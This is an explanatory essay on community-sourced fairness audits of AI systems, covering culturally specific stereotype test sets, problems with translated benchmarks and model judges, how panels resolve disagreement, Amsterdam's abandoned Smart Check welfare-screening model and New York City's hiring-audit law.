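For *SHADES*, Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 native and fluent speakers of 16 languages, who wrote down as many stereotypes as they could think of from places where they had lived. The group translated each one into English and then into the other languages, and the speakers marked where people would recognise it. Results for Llama 3 and Qwen2 models varied with the language and the kind of stereotype. SHADES scores compare the probabilities of the words that differ between the two sentences in a pair. WinoQueer uses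 a different scoring method, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

*HESEIA* (Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Argentina in which high-school teachers wrote sentences during a course on bias in AI, then had their students write more about the subjects they were studying. Participants recorded the sentences in EDIA, software that shows which version of a sentence is more likely according to a language model. One music student wrote that cuarteto, a popular style from Córdoba, is for uneducated people, a stereotype that few test sets written in the United States would include.

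The researchers then asked four models whether each sentence expressed a stereotype. Gemini 1.5 Flash failed to recognise stereotypes in 53% of the HESEIA sentences, against 33% of those in a Spanish version of CrowS-Pairs, an older American test set. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 37% and 22%. Local stereotypes may well be harder for models to recognise, but some of the answers counted as failures may be correct. For example, HESEIA includes a question about how someone rich and from Argentina has never been to jail, apparently written as a contrast to a similar sentence about a poor Venezuelan. A model could reasonably answer that the sentence about the Argentinian expresses no stereotype.

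Test sets for India cover both stereotypes and everyday questions. *FairI Tales* (2025) presents INDIC-BIAS, which covers caste, religion, region and tribe. The paper found negative bias against marginalised groups across 14 models. In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues tested whether chatbots give Indian users useful and trustworthy answers. They interviewed civil society organisations about what people need to know on health, law, education and money, and native speakers then wrote the questions. One question is whether someone with low blood pressure can fast for Shivratri, a Hindu festival.

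Samiksha could help a fairness auditor find out whether Assamese speakers get worse advice than Hindi speakers. But native speakers wrote separate questions for each language, so a lower score in Assamese could also mean that the Assamese questions were harder.

| Test set | Who supplied the content | Size | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoQueer | 295 LGBTQ+ survey respondents | 45,540 pairs | English |
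| SHADES | 43 native and fluent speakers | 304 stereotypes, 443 contrasts | 16 |
| HESEIA | 370 teachers and 5,370 students | 45,416 sentences | Spanish |
| INDIC-BIAS | Researchers, with topics that experts checked | Over 20,000 templates | Not compared here |
| Samiksha | Native speakers and 14 civil society organisations | Over 23,000 questions | 10 Indian languages and English |

### Checking and pairing the items

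Members of a community often disagree about whether a stereotype exists. In one class on the Argentine course, each teacher wrote sentences on a worksheet, folded it to hide the answers and passed it to a neighbour, who did the same. When the sheets came back, teachers from the same region could see how differently they perceived the same biases.

In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) let participants both contribute stereotypes and check them. Participants saw a nationality paired with a trait, rated how well known the association was in their region, and could add new associations for others to rate. 83 people from 15 countries produced 4,789 associations. Only about a quarter got a second rating, so most reflect one person's judgment.

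Keeping only the associations that group members agree on could remove many of the insults that an audit is meant to catch. Among associations with more than one rating, negative traits were almost three times as common in the most disputed ones as in the rest. People were also more likely to report positive and neutral traits as well known when the traits concerned their own group.

Writing the contrast can be just as hard. In French, changing "women are nice" to "men are nice" also changes the ending of "nice". Some English stereotypes don't allow a swap at all. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) gives the example "Working women can't be good mothers", where replacing "women" with "men" means replacing "mothers" too. The paper removed such cases and sentences with the wrong word order, which left only 194 of the 304 SHADES stereotypes in English and 158 in Chinese.

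Jobs cause a similar problem in Goa, a small Indian state where some communities take their identity from an occupation. Barbosa, Padó and Weeber (2026) point out in *AmchiBias* that a model may link toddy tappers with tapping palm trees because that is their job. The researchers replaced such details with phrases like "working long hours", which makes the comparison fairer but removes some of the local detail the test set was meant to capture.

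### Why translated tests mislead

Translating an English test set is much cheaper than writing a new one. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) translated 362 English items into seven languages and tested ten small open models on them. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Every model scored highest in English, where the average was 0.536, compared with 0.506 in Hindi and 0.505 in Swahili. A developer might present this as evidence that the models are less biased in Hindi.

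To check whether the drop was just noise, Kumar reworded the English items and scored them again. The drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than the drop from rewording. The correlation between items' original and new scores was 0.48 after rewording but only 0.23 after translation. Scores on the translated items were as far from 0.5 as before, but some had moved to the other side of it.

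Suppose a model scores 0.6 on each of ten items in English, but in Hindi scores 0.6 on five of them and 0.4 on the other five. Its average falls from 0.6 in English to 0.5 in Hindi, but it still favours one group or the other just as strongly on every item.

Translation sometimes removes the difference a test item depends on. In 37 pairs, the two sentences became identical, mostly because the English versions differed only in "he" and "she" and the other language did not mark the difference. Kumar removed these pairs because any model would have scored as perfectly neutral on them.

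A well-translated test set can still ask about the stereotypes of another society. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) adapted BBQ, an American set of questions, for Spain, which required checking each stereotype, changing some, and adding new ones from a public survey. *SESGO* (2025) kept BBQ questions only where the stereotype also applied in Latin America, and wrote most of its 4,156 prompts from scratch.

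*BharatBBQ* (2025), which covers Indian stereotypes in English and seven Indian languages, found significantly more bias in the Indian languages than in English, the opposite of Kumar's pattern. The content may explain why the results differ, because in Hindi a model could have learned a stereotype about an Indian region better than one about an American minority. The two studies also scored different things, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

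A neutral score can also mean that the model doesn't understand the language. The models that Barbosa and colleagues tested scored close to a neutral 50 in Konkani, Goa's official language, but most showed strong stereotypes in English. After checking comprehension with control sentences, the researchers concluded that the general multilingual models did not understand Konkani and that those built for Indian languages knew too little about Goa.

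Starting from text that local people wrote avoids many of these problems. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) built 12,000 items from Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. But the posts differ between languages, so a gap between the French and German scores could come from the posts rather than the language. Auditors have to choose between items that match across languages and items that people in each place would write.

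### How test sets lose their value

Stereotypes change, so a test set based on them can become outdated. For *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), 20 Indian teachers, academics and native speakers reviewed a list of stereotypes before it was used, and the researchers removed or reworded some that the reviewers found too archaic. A test set may not get another such review after it is published. If people stop joking about drummers, for example, a model can pass the item based on that joke and still repeat the joke that replaced it.

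Publishing a test set also lets developers train on it, either deliberately or because copies end up in text collected from the web. A model can then learn the right answers to those items without becoming fairer in other uses. Mitchell and colleagues require users to accept a licence that forbids training on SHADES. They restrict access more tightly for languages with few resources, partly because a large batch of generated stereotypes could make up a noticeable share of the text available in those languages. Keeping the items secret would protect them better but would prevent outsiders from checking their quality.

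A test set written with a community reflects the views of the people who took part. Most WinoQueer respondents were American, and older people, Black people and Native Americans were under-represented. In Qadri and colleagues' 2023 discussions of AI-generated images, Indian participants from an oppressed caste discussed in depth the demeaning depictions of Dalits, and other participants did not. Without those participants, a test set based on the discussions would probably have left these depictions out, and audits that used it would have missed them too.

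Much of what respondents said disappears when researchers turn it into a score. One version of BERT scored 64 on WinoQueer overall, but 92 on sentences about "LGBTQ" people and 27 on those about pansexual people. Felkner and colleagues also trained 16 models further on tweets about LGBTQ+ topics, which cut the average score from 66.5 to 49.5, close to the ideal of 50. But the largest GPT-2 model ended up at 37 and was now more likely to apply the stereotypes to straight people. The researchers say nobody has worked out what such a score means.

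### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

A test set covers only what its writers thought to include, while a language model can respond to any question. Some researchers and companies therefore use models in place of survey respondents and raters. They prompt the model to take on an identity, for example with "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America", and ask their question as many times as they like.

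*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four models with answers from 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to. The comparison could therefore show whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or those of imitators.

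When asked what it is like to belong to a group, the models often answered more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. Wang and colleagues tested four models on six measures of similarity, giving 24 comparisons for each identity. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because people rarely state their identity when they write online, so text that mentions an identity is often written by someone who doesn't share it.

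The models' answers also varied less than people's. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions on the researchers' scale. When prompted to answer as non-binary people, models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while real participants described using different pronouns and disagreeing about who counts as non-binary. Collecting more responses from such a model would reduce the margin of error but would not add new opinions.

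Wang and colleagues blame this flattening on training that rewards the most likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the usual training measure, cross-entropy, penalises overconfidence. Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 on a question. A model that predicts 60% and 40% has an average loss of

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

while one that predicts 90% and 10% has a loss of

−(0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.98

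Lower is better, so this training favours the model that matches the split. Later training to make models helpful and inoffensive may cause more of the flattening, which would fit the two GPT models being especially flat.

The result from Wang and colleagues most relevant to audits comes from a task of judging whether messages are toxic. They found no sign that models resembled outsiders more than group members on this task, because the stated identity made little difference to the answers. They conclude that replacing people may sometimes be acceptable for such tasks. But if telling a model to answer as a Black person barely changes its ratings, a panel of simulated Black raters gives an auditor little more than the model's default ratings. The experiment also used only three messages, too few to show whether a model would reproduce the disagreements between in-group and out-group raters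 recorded in ModelCitizens.

Prompts with names common among Black Americans produced answers closer to those of real Black participants than prompts with the label "Black man" or "Black woman" did, with some exceptions. Making the model's word choices more random increased the variety of answers, but GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers matched people's range of views.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones may imitate people better. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as developers train models the same way, but they leave open what would happen if training data recorded who wrote each text. Giving the model a real person's earlier ratings, as the PLURIHARMS researchers did, may work better than giving it a label, but people still have to supply those ratings.

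### Models as judges

An auditor can also ask a model to score outputs against a set of criteria without assigning it a persona. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, tested this in a pilot for Samiksha. Three chatbots answered 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Native speakers and two models, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, rated the answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

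The model judges gave almost every answer top marks, while the people the answers were for were stricter and their scores varied more. The judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. An auditor who treated agreement between two models as confirmation of their scores would have been misled.

Disagreement among the speakers could explain some of this. If two speakers' ratings had a correlation of 0.25, even a judge that matched the speakers' average opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only √0.25 = 0.5 with any one of them. But 0.13 is well below that. The judges did better at ranking the chatbots by average score, broadly agreeing with people. They may therefore be good enough for a rough comparison of systems but poor at finding individual bad answers.

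The pilot measured the quality of answers, not bias. HESEIA is a more direct test, because a model can't flag a stereotype it doesn't recognise. Language also matters. Mitchell and colleagues asked five small models whether statements reflected stereotypes and got no meaningful answers in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Marathi.

In the full Samiksha study, Bhat and colleagues found that training model judges on some of its 150,000 human assessments made them more reliable, though they still had limitations across languages. A developer that wants to use a model judge in Assamese therefore first has to pay Assamese speakers for ratings.

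### Letting models search while people decide

Models are better suited to producing suggestions for people to check. A Goan researcher chose the 37 groups for AmchiBias and had GPT-4o mini suggest stereotypes about them. Three Goans from different regions and religious communities then judged the 370 suggestions separately, and the researchers kept the 316 that at least two recognised. In *Scalable and Culturally Specific Stereotype Dataset Construction via Human-LLM Collaboration*, Ma, Guerrerio and Vosoughi also combined people's work with a model's to cover several Spanish-speaking countries at lower cost.

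As with the model-written sentences in Nigerian English, people who only check suggestions may not notice what is missing. A list can get 85% approval and still omit the insult Goans hear most often. Asking checkers to write their own list before they see the model's would reveal some of these gaps.

Models can also help find stereotypes that nobody has listed in advance. For *StereoTales* (2026), researchers had 23 models write stories and looked for traits that often went with particular kinds of characters. People still have to decide which of these associations are harmful. The 247 people who did so were all in the UK, although the stories were in ten languages.

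The same division of labour works when an audit has too many outputs for people to read. Suppose community members write the criteria and a model applies them to 10,000 outputs, flagging 300. Members then check 200 of the flagged outputs and find that 150 are demeaning, or 75%. They also check 400 that the model passed and find eight, or 2%. The estimated total is

300 × 0.75 + 9,700 × 0.02 = 225 + 194 = 419

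Almost half of the demeaning outputs, an estimated 194, are among those the model passed, and members would have missed them if they had checked only what it flagged. The estimate is rough because it depends on just eight cases, so members should spend more of their time on outputs the model passed. They could also use the eight cases to look for a kind of insult that the criteria don't yet describe.

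## Who speaks for a community and who decides

Every method that draws on a community's knowledge relies on a few people to speak for many. Someone has to choose those people, decide what to report when they disagree, and decide whether the developer must act on their verdict. An organiser can handle one of these well and another badly, for example by choosing a panel carefully but giving it no power, or by giving a veto to a panel of friends.

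### Who gets asked

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò describes a phone call in which a freelance journalist offered him a story she had been planning, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a philosophy professor and did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents came to the United States under immigration rules that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him get into selective classes and then university. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he and the journalist probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

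Táíwò thinks this happens all the time. Schools, employers and prisons filter out most of the people who suffer worst from an injustice long before anyone holds a meeting about it. If the organisers then defer to whoever is present, the best-off members of the group set its priorities, which he calls "elite capture". He accepts that the person they defer to may well know more than anyone else in the room, but he objects that the organisers don't question how people came to be in the room.

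Fairness audits are vulnerable to this. Several of those described earlier recruited students, academics or people at an AI conference. An auditor of a welfare system who advertises online for a weekday workshop will probably hear from few of the people who most fear an investigation. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a three-year project on public space in Montréal that recruited through community organisations, paid participants and offered sessions online and in person. This widens the pool of participants, but the organisations still decide whom to approach.

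Pearlman and Williams (2022), in *Why You Ought to Defer*, describe a nonbinary customer who tells a café owner that marking the all-gender toilet with a mermaid or an alien is harmful, but doesn't have time to explain why. They argue that the owner should believe the customer unless there is a good reason not to, because the customer has relevant experience that the owner lacks. They also argue that an owner who remains unconvinced should usually take down the sign anyway.

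They reply to Táíwò that listeners also have a duty to seek out members of the group in different circumstances. They add that when members contradict each other and none seems more trustworthy than the others, the listener no longer has to defer to any of them. This limits how much the duty can help an auditor, because a panel that includes people in different circumstances is also more likely to disagree.

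Tilton and Toole argue in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference* that listeners should give special weight to what marginalised people say about their own oppression, then find out why they say it. People who simply defer stop asking questions. A developer who bans "articulate" from an AI tool's performance reviews without learning why the word is a problem may see nothing wrong when the tool writes "well-spoken" instead. Habitual deference also leaves all of this work to marginalised people, since nobody else learns to do it.

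Táíwò's alternative is to build new rooms. After Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply in 2014, residents complained about the colour and smell, but the state's environmental agency insisted that the water was safe. Residents handed out sampling kits and worked with scientists who could test the water for lead. Together they proved the agency wrong, and the state later agreed to a $600 million settlement. The example suits problems that a laboratory can confirm. Residents and scientists auditing a chatbot for insults would also need a way to handle disagreement about what counts as an insult.

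### When the panel splits

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair asks a job centre's chatbot how working more hours would affect her benefits. The chatbot answers correctly but begins, "It's inspiring that you have a job." An auditor asks nine disabled people to rate the reply from 1 (definitely fine) to 4 (definitely demeaning).

| | Ratings | Number who object (3 or 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Three wheelchair users | 4, 4, 3 | 3 |
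| Six people with other disabilities | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

The reply passes by a majority vote of five to four. Voting takes little effort and protects an audit from one careless rater. But *What Majority Labels Hide* cites evidence that disagreement can persist however many ratings researchers collect, so carelessness can't explain all of it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups consistently considered unsafe some items that the majority had called safe. The pattern was weaker for groups that made up most of the raters, such as women and White people.

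The details of a voting rule also affect which harms are reported. *ECHO* (2025) let each person name at most two harms per case and generally kept those that at least half had named. If 60% of people name a loss of privacy and 40% name an insult, the results include only the loss of privacy.

Arbitration adds a person who considers both sides. In STAR, the red-teaming experiment at Google DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each conversation and explain their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers chose this method because red teaming has to end in a clear recommendation. The method also showed that some disagreements arose because raters had read the rules differently, for instance on whether a hateful short story counts as a violation, and a developer can fix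 that by rewriting the rule.

An arbitrator in the job-centre case might decide that "inspiring" is acceptable when someone asks for encouragement but demeaning here, because the woman had only asked about benefits. However, the case might never reach an arbitrator, because only 18 of the 36 possible pairs of raters on this panel disagree by enough to need one. Of the other 18 pairs, both raters accept the reply in ten, both object in six, and they disagree by a single point in two. STAR also matched raters to the group under attack. If the auditor had recorded that group as "wheelchair users" instead of "disabled people", every pair would have objected.

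An auditor who reports the views separately would write that all three wheelchair users objected and five of the other six people did not. This keeps the information that the vote discards, but the developer still has to decide what to do. Results from small subgroups are also unreliable. If the four objections had fallen at random among the nine people, all three wheelchair users would have objected about 5% of the time. The auditor should therefore ask more wheelchair users before drawing a conclusion.

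Software can keep different groups' views separate on a larger scale. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes "jury learning", in which a model predicts each rater's judgement and the developer chooses how much weight each group gets. The developer has to state the weights openly, but no formula can determine what they should be.

In a deliberation, the panel discusses the reply before deciding. The wheelchair users might explain that strangers congratulate them for buying milk, and the two people who gave a 2 might change their minds. The reply would then fail, six to three. But a confident speaker could just as easily persuade two of the objectors that they were making a fuss, and the reply would pass, seven to two.

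| Method | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable, five to four |
| Arbitration | Demeaning unless the user has asked for encouragement |
| Separate reporting | Demeaning to wheelchair users, acceptable to most others |
| Deliberation | Demeaning, six to three |

Discussion tends to bring people's opinions closer together. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the most extreme opinions in each group moved closer after people discussed policy questions. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), groups also became less divided when an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine drafted statements for them to agree on. Its first drafts gave minority views weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, but the drafts it revised after criticism gave those views more weight. These experiments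 were about political and policy opinions, and a narrower range of opinion doesn't show whether people learned something or gave in.

An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by collecting ratings before anyone talks, since nobody can recover independent opinions after a discussion. In Montréal, residents each scored pictures of streets on their own, then discussed them in small groups and gave a joint score. Mushkani treats the individual and joint scores as different kinds of evidence and records the disagreements that remain.

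Participants also need a way to say they can't choose. In another part of the Montréal project, people compared pictures of public spaces from an image generator before and after the researchers had tuned it to local preferences. In 2,100 comparisons, they chose "neutral" 52.4% of the time, the tuned version 33.3%, and the original version about 14%. An auditor who dropped the neutral answers would report that people preferred the tuned version 70% of the time.

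### Amsterdam's Smart Check

However an auditor words the panel's verdict, somebody else usually decides whether to act on it. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair system for screening welfare applications is an unusually detailed example, because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems with a larger share of them, and avoid bias against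 vulnerable groups.

According to Lighthouse Reports, one of the news organisations that investigated the project, the model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type designed so that people can see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for investigation. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

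The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged applications without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
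| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the last. As with COMPAS, which group appears disadvantaged depends on the metric. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones, and men were 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

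To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other cases. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a problem application. When the city tested the retrained model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrong flags.

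As a side effect, the correction substantially widened both the gap in how often flags were wrong and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended. It was no better than caseworkers at identifying whom to investigate, although internal tests had suggested a 20% improvement in accuracy.

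Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias had reversed. The city had probably set the threshold too low, which would explain how many people were flagged but not the change in who was flagged. Chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were women, each group would have had 800 people. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The city therefore had good reason to doubt that its correction had worked, but weaker evidence that the model was now biased against women.

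Many of the people Smart Check would affect had opposed it from the start. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Over three meetings, its members persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop some that could introduce bias, including age. But in March 2022, before the city had any test results, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot would have scored nearly 1,600 people to find about 48 cases of fraud.

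The city went ahead with the project, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended it in November 2023, after the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The team had wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. The council's advice affected the inputs, but the project ended because of test results and the prospect of political criticism.

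The reversal in the pilot shows that a correction can work on old applications and fail on new ones. Another correction might have worked, since the city tried only one method and ran one short pilot. The journalists had to rely on totals from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Their accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

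The pilot did not prove the council right about everything either. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by the city's own analysis, were also biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory. The city could have checked its caseworkers for bias without building a model to replace them. But the council mainly objected to scoring applicants at all, and that objection would have applied even if the pilot had been perfectly unbiased.

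### How much influence participants have

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for involving people to make a project look legitimate without letting them affect it. Mona Sloane and colleagues made a well-known version of this criticism in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022). Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026) summarises the concern as communities supplying data or legitimacy without getting real influence or benefit in return.

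Smart Check only partly fits the charge, because the council did change the design. But Goelzer (2024), in *Slimme Check*, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". Someone who read only that might assume the council had supported the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city uses to inform the public about Smart Check, marks the system as "out of use" but still lists more equal treatment and better selection of cases among its advantages. That list does not reflect the pilot's results.

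*Voices in the Loop* maps 131 participatory AI projects around the world. People most often took part in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57), and much less often in training (16) or developing the model (9). Communities led 39 of the projects. Only six were participatory audits, and three were "co-governance".

These figures can't be used to estimate how often participants have a lot of influence, because Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for participants to influence decisions. About half of the projects are in North America and Europe, partly because documents in English are easier to find. The mapping also records whether people could influence a decision, not whether they changed it. In the Montréal paper, Mushkani cites research showing that organisations often involve people only after setting the objective, the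 purchasing terms and the rules for evaluation.

The mapping offers more useful questions for checking a particular claim: who took part, at what stage, which decision they could affect, and how their views reached the people who made it. In the case of Smart Check, a council of 15 became involved two years after design began. It could affect the choice of inputs, and it gave its views in three meetings with city staff.

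### Pay, distress and control of data

Taking part can also harm participants. Half of the attacks on each group in STAR came from members of that group, so a Black woman might have spent an afternoon trying to make a chatbot insult Black women. Other people then rated an average of at least 58 conversations each, although many of these were about other subjects. Matching raters to the targeted group may improve detection, but it means that members of that group have to read the worst material about them.

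Weidinger and colleagues paid participants for their time at a local living wage, so that nobody gained by rushing, and gave them breaks and chances to opt out. These are sensible minimum conditions for any audit of this kind, but participants still have to explain their own mistreatment repeatedly, a burden that Pearlman and Williams also warn about.

Some communities also want to control what happens to their knowledge after they share it. Many Indigenous peoples claim authority over data about them as a group, which is known as Indigenous data sovereignty. Researchers ordinarily ask each participant for consent, but if a story belongs to a whole community, one member's consent may not be enough to justify putting it in a public test set. The Hawaiian teachers who feared putting their materials online had a similar worry. *Voices in the Loop* cites Indigenous language projects in which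 the community sets the licence for its data, and its own atlas lets communities ask for details to be removed or restricted.

Such control makes an audit harder for outsiders to check. Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists suggests a compromise. Because of European privacy law, the city kept the applicants' records, ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. A community could likewise keep its own test items and run them for auditors. Lighthouse Reports found this process slow and had to trust the city's figures, as auditors would have to trust the community's.

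### The developer's side

One reasonable worry for developers is cost, which multiplies as an audit covers more groups. Suppose an auditor wants 100 conversations about each combination of five ethnic groups and three genders, or 1,500 in total. Separating disabled from non-disabled people doubles that to 3,000, and adding four religions brings it to 12,000. Even with money available, auditors may fail to recruit enough people. STAR's researchers could not find as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted.

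Delay can also hurt the people an audit is meant to protect, if the existing system is worse. A data scientist who had worked on Smart Check pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that it kept their biases in place. Conflicting demands are even harder to handle than delay. The council's members wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and the distrust that welfare recipients face, but city officials replied that national law limited what they could change. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would have backed Smart Check in any form.

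The developer's best argument for keeping the final decision is that it is responsible for the outcome. Groot Wassink had to answer to the elected city council, while the Participation Council's 15 members had no mandate from the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. Táíwò also warns that deference lets people pass their own responsibility to someone else. A company that released a harmful product because a panel had approved it would still be responsible for the harm.

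But that argument depends on the decision-maker being answerable to someone. Members of the elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot, and one said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. So for a while, city staff could overrule the people affected without having to persuade the council.

In the Montréal paper, Mushkani proposes standing panels of residents that would keep a public record of which questions tests can settle and which remain in dispute. The panels could recommend that a city pause or revise a system, and the city would state in advance who has the power to do either. A city could still ignore a recommendation, as Amsterdam did. Under a stronger rule, a panel's formal objection would suspend a project until elected representatives voted on it. In Amsterdam, that rule would have put Smart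 Check before the city council in March 2022, a year before council members heard of it.

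## What laws and standards ask of auditors

A panel of residents can suspend a project only if a rule gives it that power, and most rules on AI audits give affected people much less power. The table compares a New York City law on hiring tools, the European Union's AI Act, a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST, and two California laws signed in September 2026.

| Rule | Calculation | Sociocultural knowledge | Affected people |
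|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Required, with set formulas | Not required | Employers must tell candidates about the tool |
| EU AI Act | Developers must look for bias but choose the metric | Data must suit the local setting | Organisations "could" involve them in impact assessments |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended, "as necessary" |
| California's AB 1405 | None specified | Only if the audit's subject calls for it | No role specified |
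| California's SB 813 | None specified | None specified, only "technical expertise" | The state may consult civil society groups on its criteria |

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or classifies people for hiring or promotion. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

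For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The groups are the two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic categories that large employers use in reports to the federal government, and every combination of sex with race or ethnicity. Because the combinations are included, auditors have to check for the kind of gap that Gender Shades found among darker-skinned women.

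The law covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so it doesn't require auditors to test for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites research that attributes these gaps partly to industry lobbying. The law also omits representational harm, so an auditor can meet every requirement without reading anything the tool has written about people.

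The median can also hide differences near the top of the list, which matter most when an employer interviews only a few people. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 4%/16% = 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues found that measures that don't reflect how employers use the tools were a significant weakness of the published audits.

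City rules let auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate, according to CIO Dive. Suppose 150 of 10,000 applicants are Native American, and the tool selects 10% of them and 30% of the group with the highest selection rate. A reader could calculate the omitted ratio of 0.33 from the two selection rates, but only if they knew to check.

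The rules on who may audit require independence. An auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or have a financial interest in the tool, according to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*. The rules don't require auditors to know anything about discrimination or the groups in the table.

The law sets no minimum ratio either, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied. According to *Null Compliance*, publication was meant to help job seekers make informed choices and give employers a reason to use fairer tools. A gap has legal consequences only if somebody brings a case under another law.

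Federal civil rights law raises a question of construct validity that auditors do not have to answer under Local Law 144. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the question for any screening device under federal law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the part of federal law that raises this question.

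### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers soon after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law by not posting an audit, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required, which the study calls "null compliance".

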